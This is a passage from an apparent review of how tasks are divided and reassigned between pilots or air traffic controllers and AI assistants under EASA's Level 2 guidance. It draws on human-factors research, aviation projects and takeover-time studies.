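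For a Level 2A system that configures the aircraft on the pilot's command, only the "Decides" column would change.

### From airline procedures to system design

EASA notes that airline policy and crew resource management currently define what the pilot flying and the pilot monitoring do. With collaborative AI at Level 2B, it expects developers to define the roles and tasks. Its documentation requirements have much the same effect at Level 2A, because the applicant (the company seeking approval) must describe how tasks are divided.

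The applicant first lists the operators who will use the system, with their roles, responsibilities and expected training, and then each operator's goals and high-level tasks. The applicant then writes a *concept of operations*, which describes how people will use the system. It includes the division of tasks, the conditions in which the system may operate, and scenarios that run from a triggering event through a sequence of actions. EASA wants these scenarios to cover cases where the AI performs badly as well as normal flights. Finally, engineers break down the system's functions and assign them to specific hardware and software.

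This shift moves decisions from airlines to manufacturers. An airline that finds a call-out confusing can rewrite its manual and retrain its pilots. If it wanted the pilot to lower the gear instead of the AI, it would probably need the manufacturer to change an approved design. The difference is one of degree, because manufacturers already recommend procedures that airlines adapt, and EASA expects airlines to be able to customise collaborative systems. Building the division of tasks into the aircraft would also help pilots who change airlines, because they would find the same division in their new cockpit.

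EASA wants applicants to involve operators' representatives from planning through to approval, and to document that involvement, so that operators' knowledge stays in the process. For an experimental taxiing system that EASA presents as a worked example of Level 2A, Boeing's research team consulted one human-performance expert and one representative of the flight crew. That may be enough for early research, but one pilot is unlikely to know how crews at different airlines and airports work.

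### Boeing's auto-taxi system

The Boeing system drives an airliner between the runway and the gate. It listens to the ground controller's instructions, reads them back over the radio, and plans and displays a route. The pilots confirm it and activate the system, which then controls thrust, steering and brakes and responds to obstacles. The system stops at every holding point unless the controller has cleared the aircraft to continue. The pilot who would normally taxi the aircraft monitors the system and can take over at any time.

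The pilots keep several easily overlooked tasks. They make sure the airport maps are current, read notices about temporary changes, and judge whether conditions suit the system. Boeing identified such responsibilities with System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method in which engineers model an operation as a set of control loops and look for unsafe control actions. The list also covers air traffic control, other aircraft and the airline staff who load the maps. An automated route depends on all of them, so a table that divides tasks only between the pilot and the AI would be incomplete.

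The read-back is hard to classify because the system sends it without asking a pilot, although the crew can correct it afterwards. Boeing acknowledges that this gives the system some authority of its own, which is a feature of Level 2B, but argues that a system should have the level it most closely resembles. Under EASA's rule, however, a system's highest capability sets its level, so the read-back could make the entire system Level 2B. EASA's rule seems better here because nobody can override a radio message once the controller has heard it. Boeing could avoid the problem by having a pilot approve each read-back, but this would add some delay on a busy frequency.

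EASA wrote in 2024 that, outside research, it had no compelling example of a Level 2 system. Its method for describing how tasks are divided between operator and AI had therefore been tested little on products close to approval.

### Choosing by strengths

Designers can use EASA's vocabulary to record a division of tasks, but not to choose one. Choosing one is called *function allocation*, and the classic method comes from a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control by a team under the psychologist Paul Fitts. The report includes a list of eleven statements comparing the abilities of people and machines. According to the list, people are better at detecting faint signals, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and using judgement. Machines are better at responding quickly and precisely, repeating routine tasks,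 storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once. Designers who apply the method literally give each function to whichever side performs it better.

This is a sensible start for the landing. A machine can extend the flaps at the right speed every time, while a pilot can judge whether gusty wind calls for a different setting. SafeTeam's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), a guide from an EU-funded aviation project, praises the list as simple, easy to understand and applicable to both physical and mental work. It adds that Fitts meant the list as a general framework, not as dogma.

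The comparison goes out of date quickly, however. Fitts counted pattern recognition as a human strength, but machine-learning systems now recognise many patterns very well. Designers can redo the comparison, but they will still be comparing one function at a time. If they automate everything a machine does better, the operator is left with whatever remains, as Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The remaining tasks may not form a job that a person can do well.

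Fitts's method also offers only two answers, human or machine. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, described ten levels of automation between a person who does everything and a computer that ignores the person. The middle of the scale is the most useful for Level 2A:

| Level | What the computer does | The flap example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Suggests one option | Displays "flaps 2" |
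| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | Moves the flaps after the pilot presses a button |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Moves the flaps after five seconds unless the pilot refuses |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Moves the flaps and displays a message |

A Level 2A system could work at level 5, 6 or 7, although these differ a great deal for the pilot. If the pilot isn't paying attention, the flaps stay still at level 5 but move at level 6. EASA's advice on the landing gear would rule out level 7 for that task, because the pilot must be told about the action beforehand.

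The levels cause problems when designers treat them as stages to advance through. In a 2012 report quoted by SafeTeam, the US Defense Science Board called the levels unproductive as a basis for development plans, because a mission consists of many functions whose allocation can differ and change. SafeTeam adds that a single level for a whole system gives little information about its parts. EASA's levels have the same weakness. They help a regulator decide how much evidence to demand, but designers need a finer description to decide whether the operator or the AI performs a specific task, such as lowering the landing gear.

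### Choosing by stages and subtasks

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), whose four functions underlie EASA's scale, described automation in finer detail by rating each function separately. For the flaps, the system reads the airspeed, checks whether it is low enough for the next setting, selects the setting and moves the flaps. A designer could fully automate the first two functions and leave the choice of setting to the pilot.

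They also proposed a procedure in which designers pick a type and level of automation and evaluate its likely effects on the operator, such as changes in workload and situation awareness. Designers then consider reliability and cost, and revise the design if it fails. SafeTeam objects that the evaluation comes late, after designers may have spent much of their time and money on an idea they did not fully understand. It proposes studying the existing work first through *hierarchical task analysis*, a method from 1967 in which analysts break a goal into tasks and subtasks.

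SafeTeam's version begins with the current system. The analysts list the people and equipment involved and give each role a colour. They write the high-level tasks on cards, divide each into at least two subtasks, and colour every card to show which role does it. For each group of subtasks, they add a *plan* that states whether the subtasks happen in sequence, in parallel, conditionally or repeatedly. They tag each lowest-level card with one of the four functions and mark known risks. They stop when further detail would not help, and SafeTeam advises against going beyond four or five levels.

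For the flaps, the branch might look like this:

1. Read the airspeed (information acquisition).
2. Compare it with the limit for the next flap setting (information analysis).
3. Choose the setting (decision).
4. Move the flaps (action).
5. Confirm the new position (information acquisition).

The plan would be to repeat steps 1 to 5 until the landing setting is reached. To design the new system, the analysts copy the tree and recolour the cards for the steps that the AI will take over. They move the affected cards into a table to record more detail, then answer a set of questions about possible problems in the collaboration. If somebody recolours step 4, the group has to decide what happens to step 5, which a designer thinking only of "setting the flaps" might forget.

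SafeTeam intends the method for people with little training in human factors, and compares it to getting 80% of the results for 20% of the cost. The project applied it to two assistants, one for en-route air traffic controllers and one that warns pilots of an unstable approach, according to *Safe Transition to Digital Assistants for Aviation*, a summary on the EU research portal CORDIS. The summary runs to the end of 2023, before the project had tested the cockpit assistant with crews in a simulator. At that point, the evidence for the method's value was the literature behind it and the designers' own experience of using it.

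### The objection that automation creates new work

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"), Dekker and Woods (2002) attacked the idea behind all such divisions. They argued that designers who use these lists assume a machine can take over a piece of human work and leave the rest unchanged, an assumption that Sarter, Woods and Billings had named the *substitution myth* in 1997. Dekker and Woods argued that a new machine transforms the work that remains. People have to learn new skills and routines, and they develop new weaknesses that the original comparison could not have included.

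The landing example fits their argument well. The Level 2A system takes over two actions, moving the flaps and lowering the gear, but the pilot now has to know which setting the system will choose next, notice if it fails to act, decide whether to override it, and remember afterwards that the override is in force. These tasks were not on the original list because they did not exist before the system was introduced. The pilot also loses the reminder of the aircraft's configuration that came from moving the lever.

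The objection has some experimental support. SafeTeam cites Berberian and colleagues (2012), who varied the amount of autopilot assistance in a flight simulator and found that pilots felt less in control of their own actions as automation increased. The later section on the operator's role covers the effects of adding monitoring to the operator's job.

But the argument does not show that automation usually makes matters worse. The ground proximity warning system, which the US required from 1974, greatly reduced the number of aircraft flown into terrain. It added a warning and left the pilots to fly the aircraft, so it was more like an added checker than a replacement for them. Designers still have to divide the work, because someone must be responsible for tasks such as operating the landing gear, and regulators will want to know who. Designers should therefore list the tasks their division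 creates and assign those too.

De Winter and Dodou (2014) defended Fitts's list, arguing that it has survived because it is simple, general and right that performance is a good reason to automate. This is a fair defence of the list as a first step, but it does not answer the objection that automation changes the operator's job.

### Interdependence analysis

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) starts from this objection. In its method, *interdependence analysis*, designers ask how the other team members could help whoever does a task, rather than who should do it.

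The analysts make a table in which each row is a capacity that some subtask requires, such as sensing the flap position. The columns set out alternative teams, each with one performer and one or more supporters. The analysts use colours to rate whether the performer can do the job reliably, can do it with less than full reliability, needs help or cannot do it. They rate each supporter by whether it can help and whether its help would improve efficiency, improve reliability or be indispensable. The members depend on each other to get the job done where help is indispensable, but the designers can choose whether to provide for help that would only improve the result.

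They then turn each useful form of help into a design requirement of one of three kinds. *Observability* means that members can see the relevant parts of each other's state. The others are predictability and directability, which Klein and colleagues had already identified as needs of joint activity. For the landing system, part of the table might read:

| Capacity | AI as performer | Pilot as supporter | Resulting requirement |
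|---|---|---|---|
| Sense the flap position | Usually reliable, but a sensor can fail | Can improve reliability by checking a separate gauge | Show both the commanded and the actual position |
| Choose the time to extend the flaps | Reliable if the speed is falling as planned | Can improve efficiency by slowing down early | Show the next setting and the speed at which it will happen |
| Judge whether damage or gusts call for less flap | Cannot do it alone | Indispensable | Let the pilot limit the setting in advance |

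A designer using Fitts's list might only assign the flaps to the AI. This analysis keeps the AI as the owner, which is compatible with EASA's one-owner rule, but also identifies what the AI needs from the pilot. It also gives the designer a reason to build in a limit on the flap setting, which is more useful to the pilot than an override once the flaps are moving.

Johnson and colleagues used the approach in the 2013 DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge and finished first of 26 teams, each of which controlled a simulated rescue robot through three tasks. The result is encouraging, but a competition does not separate the effect of a design method from the engineers' skill. The analysis also takes considerable effort, because the table grows with every capacity and every possible team.

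### Requirements for a sound division

In *Requirements for Effective Function Allocation*, Feigh and Pritchett (2014) reviewed the research and drew out five requirements for dividing work between agents, meaning people or machines. Designers can use these requirements to test a division, whichever method produced it.

| Requirement | Applied to the landing system |
|---|---|
| Each agent can perform each function it receives | The AI can measure speed accurately enough to choose a flap setting |
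| Each agent can perform all its functions together | The pilot can fly, talk to the tower and check the flaps and gear at the same time |
| The team can carry out the division with reasonable teamwork | The pilot does not have to exchange messages with the system over every small step |
| The division supports the dynamics of the work | It still works after a late runway change or a go-around |
| The division results from deliberate design | The pilot's tasks are more than what the engineers failed to automate |

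Fitts's method addresses only the first requirement. The second often matters more in a cockpit, since a pilot who can do each task on a quiet approach may be unable to do them all on a busy one. The third covers the work that Dekker and Woods said automation creates, because messages, checks and handovers all take time. A division that saves the pilot two lever movements can add more coordination work than it removes.

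Designers can use the requirements to reject a bad division of tasks, but not to choose between two divisions that meet them. In a companion paper, Pritchett, Kim and Feigh (2014) proposed measures for comparing divisions, including workload, interruptions, and cases where one agent is responsible for a function that another has the authority to carry out. Designers can estimate these measures in a simulation before they build anything, which addresses SafeTeam's complaint that evaluation comes too late.

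### Recent work on function allocation

Newer proposals often start with the task. Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, sort tasks by risk and complexity and match them to three roles for AI. They assign simple, low-risk tasks to an autonomous system and many tasks in the middle to an assistant or collaborator. For complex, high-risk decisions, they want people to lead and the AI to argue against them. Configuring an airliner is high-risk but fairly routine, like their example of dispensing medication. For such tasks they recommend strict human oversight, fail-safes and verification, even when a machine does part of the work.

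That recommendation is compatible with Level 2A but too general to design from, because it does not specify whether the AI or the pilot should decide on the flaps, or who should check the speed. Afroogh and colleagues also report a medical analysis by Dai and Singh (2023) that does not fit a simple rule linking risk to the amount of automation. AI worked best as a first filter for low-risk patients and as a second opinion for high-risk ones, but for some patients in between, where uncertainty was greatest, it was better not to use AI.

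The research still offers more proposals than comparisons. Begum and Aqlan (2025), in *Function Allocation in Human-Machine Teaming*, searched for work published between 2000 and 2024, found 149 relevant papers and analysed 17 in detail. The largest group offered design frameworks, several of which their creators had tested only in simulation. The papers still included Fitts's principle, in the advice that people and machines should make up for each other's weaknesses, but also the view that machines must communicate and coordinate as team players. Begum and Aqlan call for research into how a team's make-up affects its results under a particular division of tasks. Seventeen papers from one database are a small sample, but if this research is missing, a designer cannot look up which division of the landing tasks is safest.

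Regulators therefore have to judge each proposed division on its own evidence. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA suggests that regulators ask early whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. With the landing system, the pilot's role would be harder in a go-around than in a calm approach, because the pilot would have to climb, follow a new route and answer the tower while checking that the AI raised the gear and retracted the flaps in the right order.

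## When can the division of tasks change, and who changes it?

In a go-around, the landing assistant from the previous section keeps controlling the flaps and gear but hands checklist reading back to the pilot. Its designers chose that change long before the flight. Other changes happen during the flight, as when a pilot asks a virtual co-pilot to take over the radio. A failure can also force a change, because the pilot must immediately take over whatever the AI was doing.

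EASA allows scheduled changes at Level 2A and live changes only at Level 2B. Forced changes can happen at either level because any system can fail.

### Scheduled changes

A Level 2A system needs a trigger for each change, such as an altitude, a speed or the pilot's press of the go-around button. Even when the pilot chooses the moment by pressing the button, the change counts as scheduled because the designers have already set the new division of tasks. Boeing claimed Level 2A for its auto-taxi system partly on the grounds that the crew and the system do not reassign tasks as they go.

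Pilots can learn scheduled changes in training and expect them in flight. They can still misjudge when a change happens if the system has registered a different flight phase from the one they think they are in. Suppose the AI takes over the landing gear at 2,000 feet, and air traffic control holds the aircraft at 2,100. A pilot who thinks the final approach has begun may assume that the AI is handling the gear when it is still the pilot's task. The display therefore has to show the phase the system has registered as well as the division of tasks.

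### Live changes under HF-09

Under Objective HF-09 in EASA's Issue 02, a system should be able to modify the allocation pattern, accept a modification, or both. The allocation scheme stays fixed, so a pilot cannot give the AI a task that the designers left out of it.

EASA describes two kinds of live change. In a *macro adjustment*, the pilot tells the AI to handle communications for the rest of the flight. In a *micro adjustment*, a pilot who is busy on the radio asks the AI to perform a single check. A macro adjustment takes one request and saves work for an hour, but the pilot has to remember it and may lose track of what controllers have said. A micro adjustment gives the pilot little to remember, but the request takes time. If a check takes five seconds, and asking the AI and hearing the result takes six, the pilot would do better to make the check alone.

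EASA also expects the pilot and the system each to know something about what the other understands of the situation. For example, before handing the radio back to the pilot, the system might need to detect that the pilot has not yet looked at a new altitude clearance.

HF-09 does not specify who starts a change. A system would seem to satisfy it whether it moved tasks only when the pilot ordered it to or also without an order.

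### The Proxima example

A task force of EASA's Scientific Committee devised *Proxima*, an imaginary virtual co-pilot for large airliners flown by one pilot, because EASA had no convincing Level 2 product to use as an example. Proxima can configure the aircraft, enter routes in the flight computer, talk to air traffic control, and identify and manage failures. Cameras and sensors track the pilot's gaze, posture, grip, heart activity and other signs so that Proxima can estimate workload and detect incapacitation.

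In EASA's scenario, an aircraft flying from Paris to Frankfurt is descending at about 10,000 feet when its automatic flight control system fails and the autopilot disconnects. The pilot decides to fly by hand until landing, which demands constant attention to the controls. Proxima monitors the aircraft and the pilot. Depending on what it detects, it may interpret information, start a conversation, operate aircraft systems or call the controller.

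EASA does not list the reassignments one by one. They might go like this:

| Event | Who starts the change | What moves |
|---|---|---|
| The autopilot fails | Nobody | Control of the flight path goes to the pilot |
| The pilot says "take the radio" | Pilot | Proxima handles communications until landing |
| Proxima detects that the busy pilot has not set up the approach | Proxima | Proxima enters the approach, unless the pilot refuses |
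| The pilot asks for a check of the landing gear | Pilot | Proxima makes one check and reports the result |

The case in the third row is the riskiest. If Proxima mistakes the pilot's concentration for overload, it may start a task that the pilot is about to do, and the two could enter conflicting routes. EASA gives the air traffic controller a small safeguarding role, which is to tell the pilot if Proxima's messages suggest that it is malfunctioning.

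Proxima is a sketch that illustrates what Level 2B means, but it provides no evidence that a pilot could work safely with such a system. EASA lists its benefits as lower workload and help in confirming a radio frequency heard through poor audio, which are far smaller than its described abilities imply.

### Adaptive and adaptable systems

Researchers have long distinguished between *adaptive* systems, in which the machine reassigns the work, and *adaptable* systems, in which the person does. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes a system as *hybrid* if either can reassign the work within set limits. Proxima would be hybrid by this definition.

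The trigger in an adaptive system can be a timer, a critical event, a drop in the operator's performance, a physiological measurement or a model of the operator. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes control of a fighter when it detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. According to the National Academies, it has saved several lives. An adaptable system would not help a pilot who has lost consciousness, because the pilot could not delegate anything to it.

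The argument for adaptable systems is that people can prepare for a change they ordered themselves. They know that it happened, when, and why. But deciding on a change and ordering it add work, and the operator may be too busy to do either when help would be most useful.

### Experiments on who makes the change

Sauer, Kao and Wastell (2012) compared the two approaches in *A Comparison of Adaptive and Adaptable Automation Under Different Levels of Environmental Stress*. They trained 36 people for three hours on a simulated industrial process and tested them for four more, partly in loud noise. One group chose its own level of automation. For the second group, the system changed the level when certain events occurred, and for the third, when their performance dropped.

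No group clearly performed best. The people who chose their own level of automation managed the process more actively and were more confident. Those whose automation responded to their performance reported the most workload, fatigue and anxiety. A person who is struggling may not want the machine's behaviour to change as well.

Kidwell, Calhoun and colleagues (2012) ran a similar comparison with people supervising several simulated unmanned vehicles. The adaptable version increased workload, but participants noticed more changes in the scene and were more confident in their decisions. Calhoun's 2021 review, which the National Academies summarise, found that adaptable automation generally did better on workload, performance and preference, but it drew on few studies. The advantage in confidence and preference therefore looks more dependable than the advantage in workload.

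Adaptive automation may still be better than help that ignores the operator's state. In Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser (2009), people supervised simulated aircraft and ground robots. They detected more changes on a map when a target-recognition aid came on in response to their performance than when it came on regardless of it. Together, the three experiments support a somewhat flexible division of tasks with a person in charge of changing it, but none used airline crews or air traffic controllers.

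### Plays and working agreements

In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, Miller and Parasuraman (2007) proposed reducing the effort of delegating by borrowing the idea of a *play* from team sports, where a coach can call a single name and every player knows what to do. A play for automation is a template of behaviour known to achieve a certain goal. The operator calls it by name and can either add restrictions or let the machine choose among the methods the play allows.

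In the landing example, designers might write a play for a late runway change. When the pilot calls it, the AI takes over the radio and speed control while the pilot enters the new route. The pilot could add a restriction, such as "leave the gear to me". This lets the pilot reassign several tasks with one short command instead of requesting each change separately.

The National Academies cite experiments in which plays reduced workload, even in conditions they were not designed for. They also say that the effect of plays on situation awareness needs more research. An operator who calls a play gives up many small decisions at once, and may be slower to notice when one no longer suits the circumstances. As of 2022, nobody had combined plays with deep learning.

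Plays also make live changes easier to test. If the pilot can only choose among eight plays, the designers need to test eight patterns and the transitions between them, instead of the 1,024 patterns that ten tasks allow.

A *working agreement* sets out in advance which tasks the machine may take, under what conditions, and what it must ask about first. For example, a pilot could agree before departure that the AI may answer routine radio calls whenever the pilot is flying by hand, but must not accept a new route. The AI can then answer these calls without being asked, and the pilot knows that it will. Such an agreement has some of the speed of an adaptive system, but the person still sets the terms.

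NASA researchers built these ideas into an experimental ground station for following airline flights. In *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task* (2018), Brandt, Lachter and colleagues had participants use the station with and without its teaming features. Participants preferred the version with these features and reported that it reduced their workload and helped them keep up with important events. The study tested the features together, so the results cannot show how much the plays or agreements contributed. Participants' preferences are also weaker evidence than fewer errors would be.

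### Sharing flights between a controller and a machine

Air traffic control suits tests of live reallocation because a controller can hand a whole aircraft to the automation and take it back. De Rooij, Tisza and Borst (2024) tested this in *Flight-Based Control Allocation* with six controllers from the Maastricht centre, which handles high-altitude traffic over north-west Europe. Each controller worked alone through the same 95-minute simulation, which had 104 flights in total and about 21 at a time. The automation could keep the flights assigned to it apart from each other, but only by changing their altitude.

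The simulator coloured each approaching flight to suggest whether the controller or the machine should handle it, and the rule for the colours varied between controllers. For one controller, the machine was to take flights that changed altitude by more than 2,000 feet, and for another it was to take level flights. Two controllers had a rule based on the sector, and the last two had suggestions to keep or delegate every flight. The controllers could ignore the colours and reassign any flight at any time.

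Five of the six controllers largely ignored them. Together, the controllers held flights for 23% of the total flight time but issued 51% of the clearances. They often took a flight, gave it a shortcut that the automation could not issue, and handed it back. In 116 cases, a controller held a flight for no more than a minute in total. These are micro adjustments in EASA's sense, and they suggest that skilled operators will make many of them if the system allows.

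Delegating more flights did not noticeably reduce workload, perhaps because traffic was light and the controllers still did half the work. They also paid less attention to the delegated flights, and one controller was surprised by an alarm about a conflict involving one of these flights.

The experiment is evidence only against crude fixed rules. The suggestions did not account for how flights affected each other, the factor the controllers considered most important. Each controller also saw only one rule, so de Rooij and colleagues could not compare the rules fairly.

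### CODA

CODA, an EU-funded project that ran from September 2023 to February 2026, developed an adaptive assistant for en-route controllers. An early description by the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the EU's air traffic research partnership, had the assistant itself deciding how to act. The later design gives the controller more say. Veyrié and colleagues describe three modes:

| Mode | What the assistant does | What the controller does |
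|---|---|---|
| Manual | Monitors and informs | Keeps every task |
| Proactive-Light | Recommends taking a task | Approves or refuses |
| Proactive-Strong | Takes a task and announces it | Can veto or reclaim it |

In every mode, the controller separates aircraft and resolves conflicts. Whether the assistant may support an action depends on the action's purpose. For example, it may support a speed change meant to smooth the flow of traffic, but not one meant to keep two aircraft apart.

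The assistant selects its mode from three measures: traffic, the controller's task load and the controller's mental state, which it estimates from signals such as brain activity. It rates each as low (1), medium (2) or high (3), both now and in the near future. The score for a measure *X* is

*S* = *w*₁ × *X*(now) + *w*₂ × *X*(predicted), where *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1.

The highest of the three scores determines the mode. Suppose the weights are equal and the assistant moves from Manual to Proactive-Light at 2.5 and back at 1.5. If traffic is medium now and the forecast is high, the score is 2.5 and the assistant starts making recommendations. If the forecast then drops to medium, the score falls to 2, but the assistant stays in Proactive-Light. The gap between the two thresholds, together with a minimum time before each switch, prevents the assistant from flipping back and forth.

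Proactive-Strong also requires a reliable estimate of the controller's mental state. This guards against bad data and is a sensible condition for starting the mode, but it can add to the controller's workload once the mode is active. If a sensor comes loose at the busiest moment, the assistant drops back to Proactive-Light and the controller has to approve each new task again.

Eight experienced controllers, spread over three workshops, helped shape the design. In the last workshop, two of them said that five seconds was much too short a limit for a veto and suggested 10 or 15 seconds. They also wanted to be able to take back any task the assistant had not yet started, and to see mode changes about five minutes ahead. These are the opinions of two people, but they show that the usefulness of an override depends on how much time the controller has to use it.

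*Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) describes a test of the finished prototype with four controllers in Madrid in March 2025. For technical reasons, the prototype allocated whole flights instead of tasks. In one setting, the controllers approved each proposed transfer. In the other, the system assigned flights automatically and the controllers could take them back. Traffic rose steadily in one scenario, declined in another and peaked twice in the third.

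According to Bonelli, vigilance and situation awareness improved, stress and fatigue fell, and there were fewer conflicts at peak traffic. Mental workload did not change significantly, partly because the controllers were still learning the system and partly because they had to monitor the AI's flights. CODA's summary of its final report, however, lists workload among the improvements. Bonelli's more cautious account seems safer, especially since there were four participants and the presentation gives no effect sizes.

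### Other projects in aviation

HAIKU, another EU-funded project, built prototypes that differ in how much work they shift between people and the AI. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) describes three of them. The first directs a startled pilot's attention to the right instruments, but the pilot keeps every task. With the second, the crew and the AI negotiate the choice of a new destination. The third assists controllers in remote air traffic control towers by carrying out repetitive tasks unless the controller vetoes them. The controller steps in when something unusual happens, such as a go-around or an aircraft that fails to leave the runway, so the tasks that return to the controller are the most demanding part of the job.

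The German Aerospace Center (DLR) developed a digital controller that coordinates with a human controller on who does what. In simulations, the pair handled up to 25% more traffic than the sector's current maximum, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations*. The result is promising, but it does not show how much of the gain came from changing the division of tasks and how much from having a second controller of any kind. In July, sUAS News' *SESAR* (2026) reported that a newer European project, HAVEN, plans a "digital ATCO" (air traffic control officer) that performs routine tasks while people keep the critical decisions.

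### When the AI fails

EASA's objective HF-06 covers complex situations in abnormal conditions, such as system failures, extreme weather or the loss of an outside data source. EASA's example is an AI that gives clearances to aircraft by voice when its radio transmitter stops working. The AI should then take four steps:

1. **Identify the problem.** The AI determines whether it has stopped working, is producing inappropriate output, or is relying on unreliable information.
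2. **Share the diagnosis.** It tells the controller that its clearances are not reaching the aircraft, and that the cause is the transmitter.
3. **Propose a solution.** It might suggest restarting a service with an emergency checklist, or withdrawing the AI from use.
4. **State the consequences.** It tells the controller which information and services will be missing afterwards.

The AI must also be able to act on the operator's arguments. For instance, a controller who hears pilots replying to the AI has good reason to doubt that the transmitter has failed.

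The main weakness of HF-06 is that it relies on a faulty system to diagnose itself. An AI that has stopped working cannot report that it has stopped, and a frozen display can look like a working one with nothing to show. Designers therefore need a separate monitor that does not share the AI's software, sensors or power supply. Other EASA objectives address part of this problem by calling for timely warnings when operating conditions become unsafe for the AI, and for training in how to respond when the AI leaves its operating limits or its confidence drops.

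EASA wrote HF-06 for Level 2B, but a Level 2A failure can be just as sudden. If the landing assistant fails on final approach, the pilot takes back the flaps, the gear and the checklist, and has to find out whether the flaps have stopped halfway and which checklist items are complete. If Proxima failed in EASA's scenario, a pilot already flying by hand would have to take back the radio, the route and the aircraft's configuration, and manage the original fault. In de Rooij's simulation, where controllers delegated between half and all of the flights present, a failure at average traffic could have returned 10 to 21 aircraft at once.

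An early warning can make a forced change in the division of tasks more orderly. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Automation roadmap* describes a future system that runs on its own under supervision and suggests returning to a lower level of automation when it risks leaving its design limits. The roadmap envisages such a system for some phases of flight by 2045. The warning would help with gradual problems, such as a developing storm, but not with a sudden loss of power.

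### How long a takeover takes

Most measurements of takeover time come from research on automated cars. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when prompted, without any emergency. Drivers took a median of 4.6 seconds if they had been monitoring the car and 6.1 seconds if they had been reading a magazine. The slowest took almost 26 seconds. Allowing only the median time would therefore give half of the drivers too little time to take over.

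These figures don't apply well to trained crews. Pilots practise handling failures in simulators, usually have more time and space to respond than drivers do, and often have a colleague who can help. But they may also have to work out what failed, what the automation had been doing and which procedure applies, whereas a driver resuming control on a motorway mostly has to steer and brake.

An operator can take control quickly without understanding the situation, as happened on Air France Flight 447. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the Airbus A330's airspeed probes over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. Within a second or two, one of the pilots announced that he had the controls. The crew never recognised that the aircraft had stalled, and it hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. The autopilot was conventional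 automation, but an AI that stopped without a clear explanation would leave a crew with the same problem.

Other evidence from aviation points to delays longer than a few seconds. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* states that a startle response usually lasts about 20 seconds. In NASA's hydraulic-leak experiment, pilots flying alone took more than three minutes on average to start the correct checklist. They were responding to an aircraft fault, not an AI failure, but their task was closer to what a pilot would have to do when an AI system fails than grasping a steering wheel is. Designers should treat the driving figures as a rough minimum for physical takeover, and measure the rest of the response with trained crews in the cockpit concerned.

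### Predictability against flexibility

With a fixed pattern, the operator always knows who has which task, and instructors can rehearse every transition. This matters a great deal in the last minutes before landing, when there is little time to discover a misunderstanding. However, the operator must handle whatever the designers did not foresee, often while already busy. A changeable pattern can move work away from an overloaded person, but with each change, both sides may neglect a task or both may attempt it.

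Whether a flexible division of tasks is worth the effort of managing it depends on the job. Configuring an airliner follows much the same order on every flight, so little is lost by fixing the division in advance, including for a go-around. Traffic in a sector varies from minute to minute, and the Maastricht controllers constantly reassigned flights when they could. A lone pilot with a failed autopilot would need flexibility even more, but would have the least attention to spare for managing it.

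For changing the division of tasks during operation, a small set of rehearsed patterns that the operator selects by name seems the best starting point. It keeps most of the predictability of a fixed division and avoids the anxiety that Sauer and colleagues found when automation responded to people's performance. The AI could propose a pattern when the operator is busy, and take tasks without approval only under terms agreed beforehand or when the operator cannot respond. No experiment has tested this combination against a fixed division with airline crews, so a manufacturer that proposed it would have to supply the evidence.

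## How does the operator's role change, and who answers for the AI's actions?

An AI system that acts changes the operator's job, whether the division of tasks is fixed or flexible. A pilot who used to extend the flaps now watches a system extend them, but EASA still expects the pilot to answer for the result.

### From doing to approving to supervising

A pilot who moves the flap lever has to know the current speed, the limit for the next setting and how the approach is going. If the AI proposes each setting and waits for a button press, the pilot needs to know only enough to judge the proposal, and can press the button without judging it. If the AI extends the flaps and reports afterwards, the approach will usually go well even if the pilot does nothing. A pilot who no longer sets the flaps has to seek out the knowledge that used to come with doing so.

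For the landing assistant of the earlier sections, the change looks like this:

| | The pilot's work |
|---|---|
| Disappears | Moving the flap and gear levers, and choosing the moment for each |
| Remains | Controlling speed, answering the checklist, deciding whether to land |
| New: watching | Following what the system has done and what it will do next |
| New: intervening | Stopping a wrong action before it takes effect |
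| New: correcting | Restoring the right setting, and making sure the system does not undo the correction |
| New: reassigning | Taking tasks back after a failure or, at Level 2B, moving them during the flight |

EASA wants applicants to identify such new skills by comparing past working practice with what the AI system will require. Operators would then learn them in theory and practice before being mentored on the job. The first pilots to use a system will have no experienced colleagues to mentor them, so the method will work better for later users.

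Coordinating with an AI partner can also take effort away from the task. *Adaptation Through Communication* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, 2024) compares all-human teams with teams that included AI partners. The teams designed delivery drones and planned their routes, and halfway through, the experimenters changed the problem without warning. The mixed teams then had more trouble with coordination and communication than the all-human teams. A design exercise has none of the time pressure of a cockpit, but a pilot has little attention to spare for managing a machine when plans suddenly change.

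### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained that a designer who automates everything possible leaves the operator with two jobs, monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails, and that people are poorly suited to both. Her examples came mostly from industrial process control.

The skills needed to take over from automation fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have lost them. Takeovers also tend to come when something unusual has happened, so the operator needs more skill than the old manual job required. Bainbridge added that the first generation of supervisors relies on skills it learned by doing the work, and that later generations will not have had the chance to learn them.

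Laboratory research on vigilance had found that even motivated people cannot monitor a display for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Designers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. If engineers installed the computer because it can process more information than a person, and faster, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

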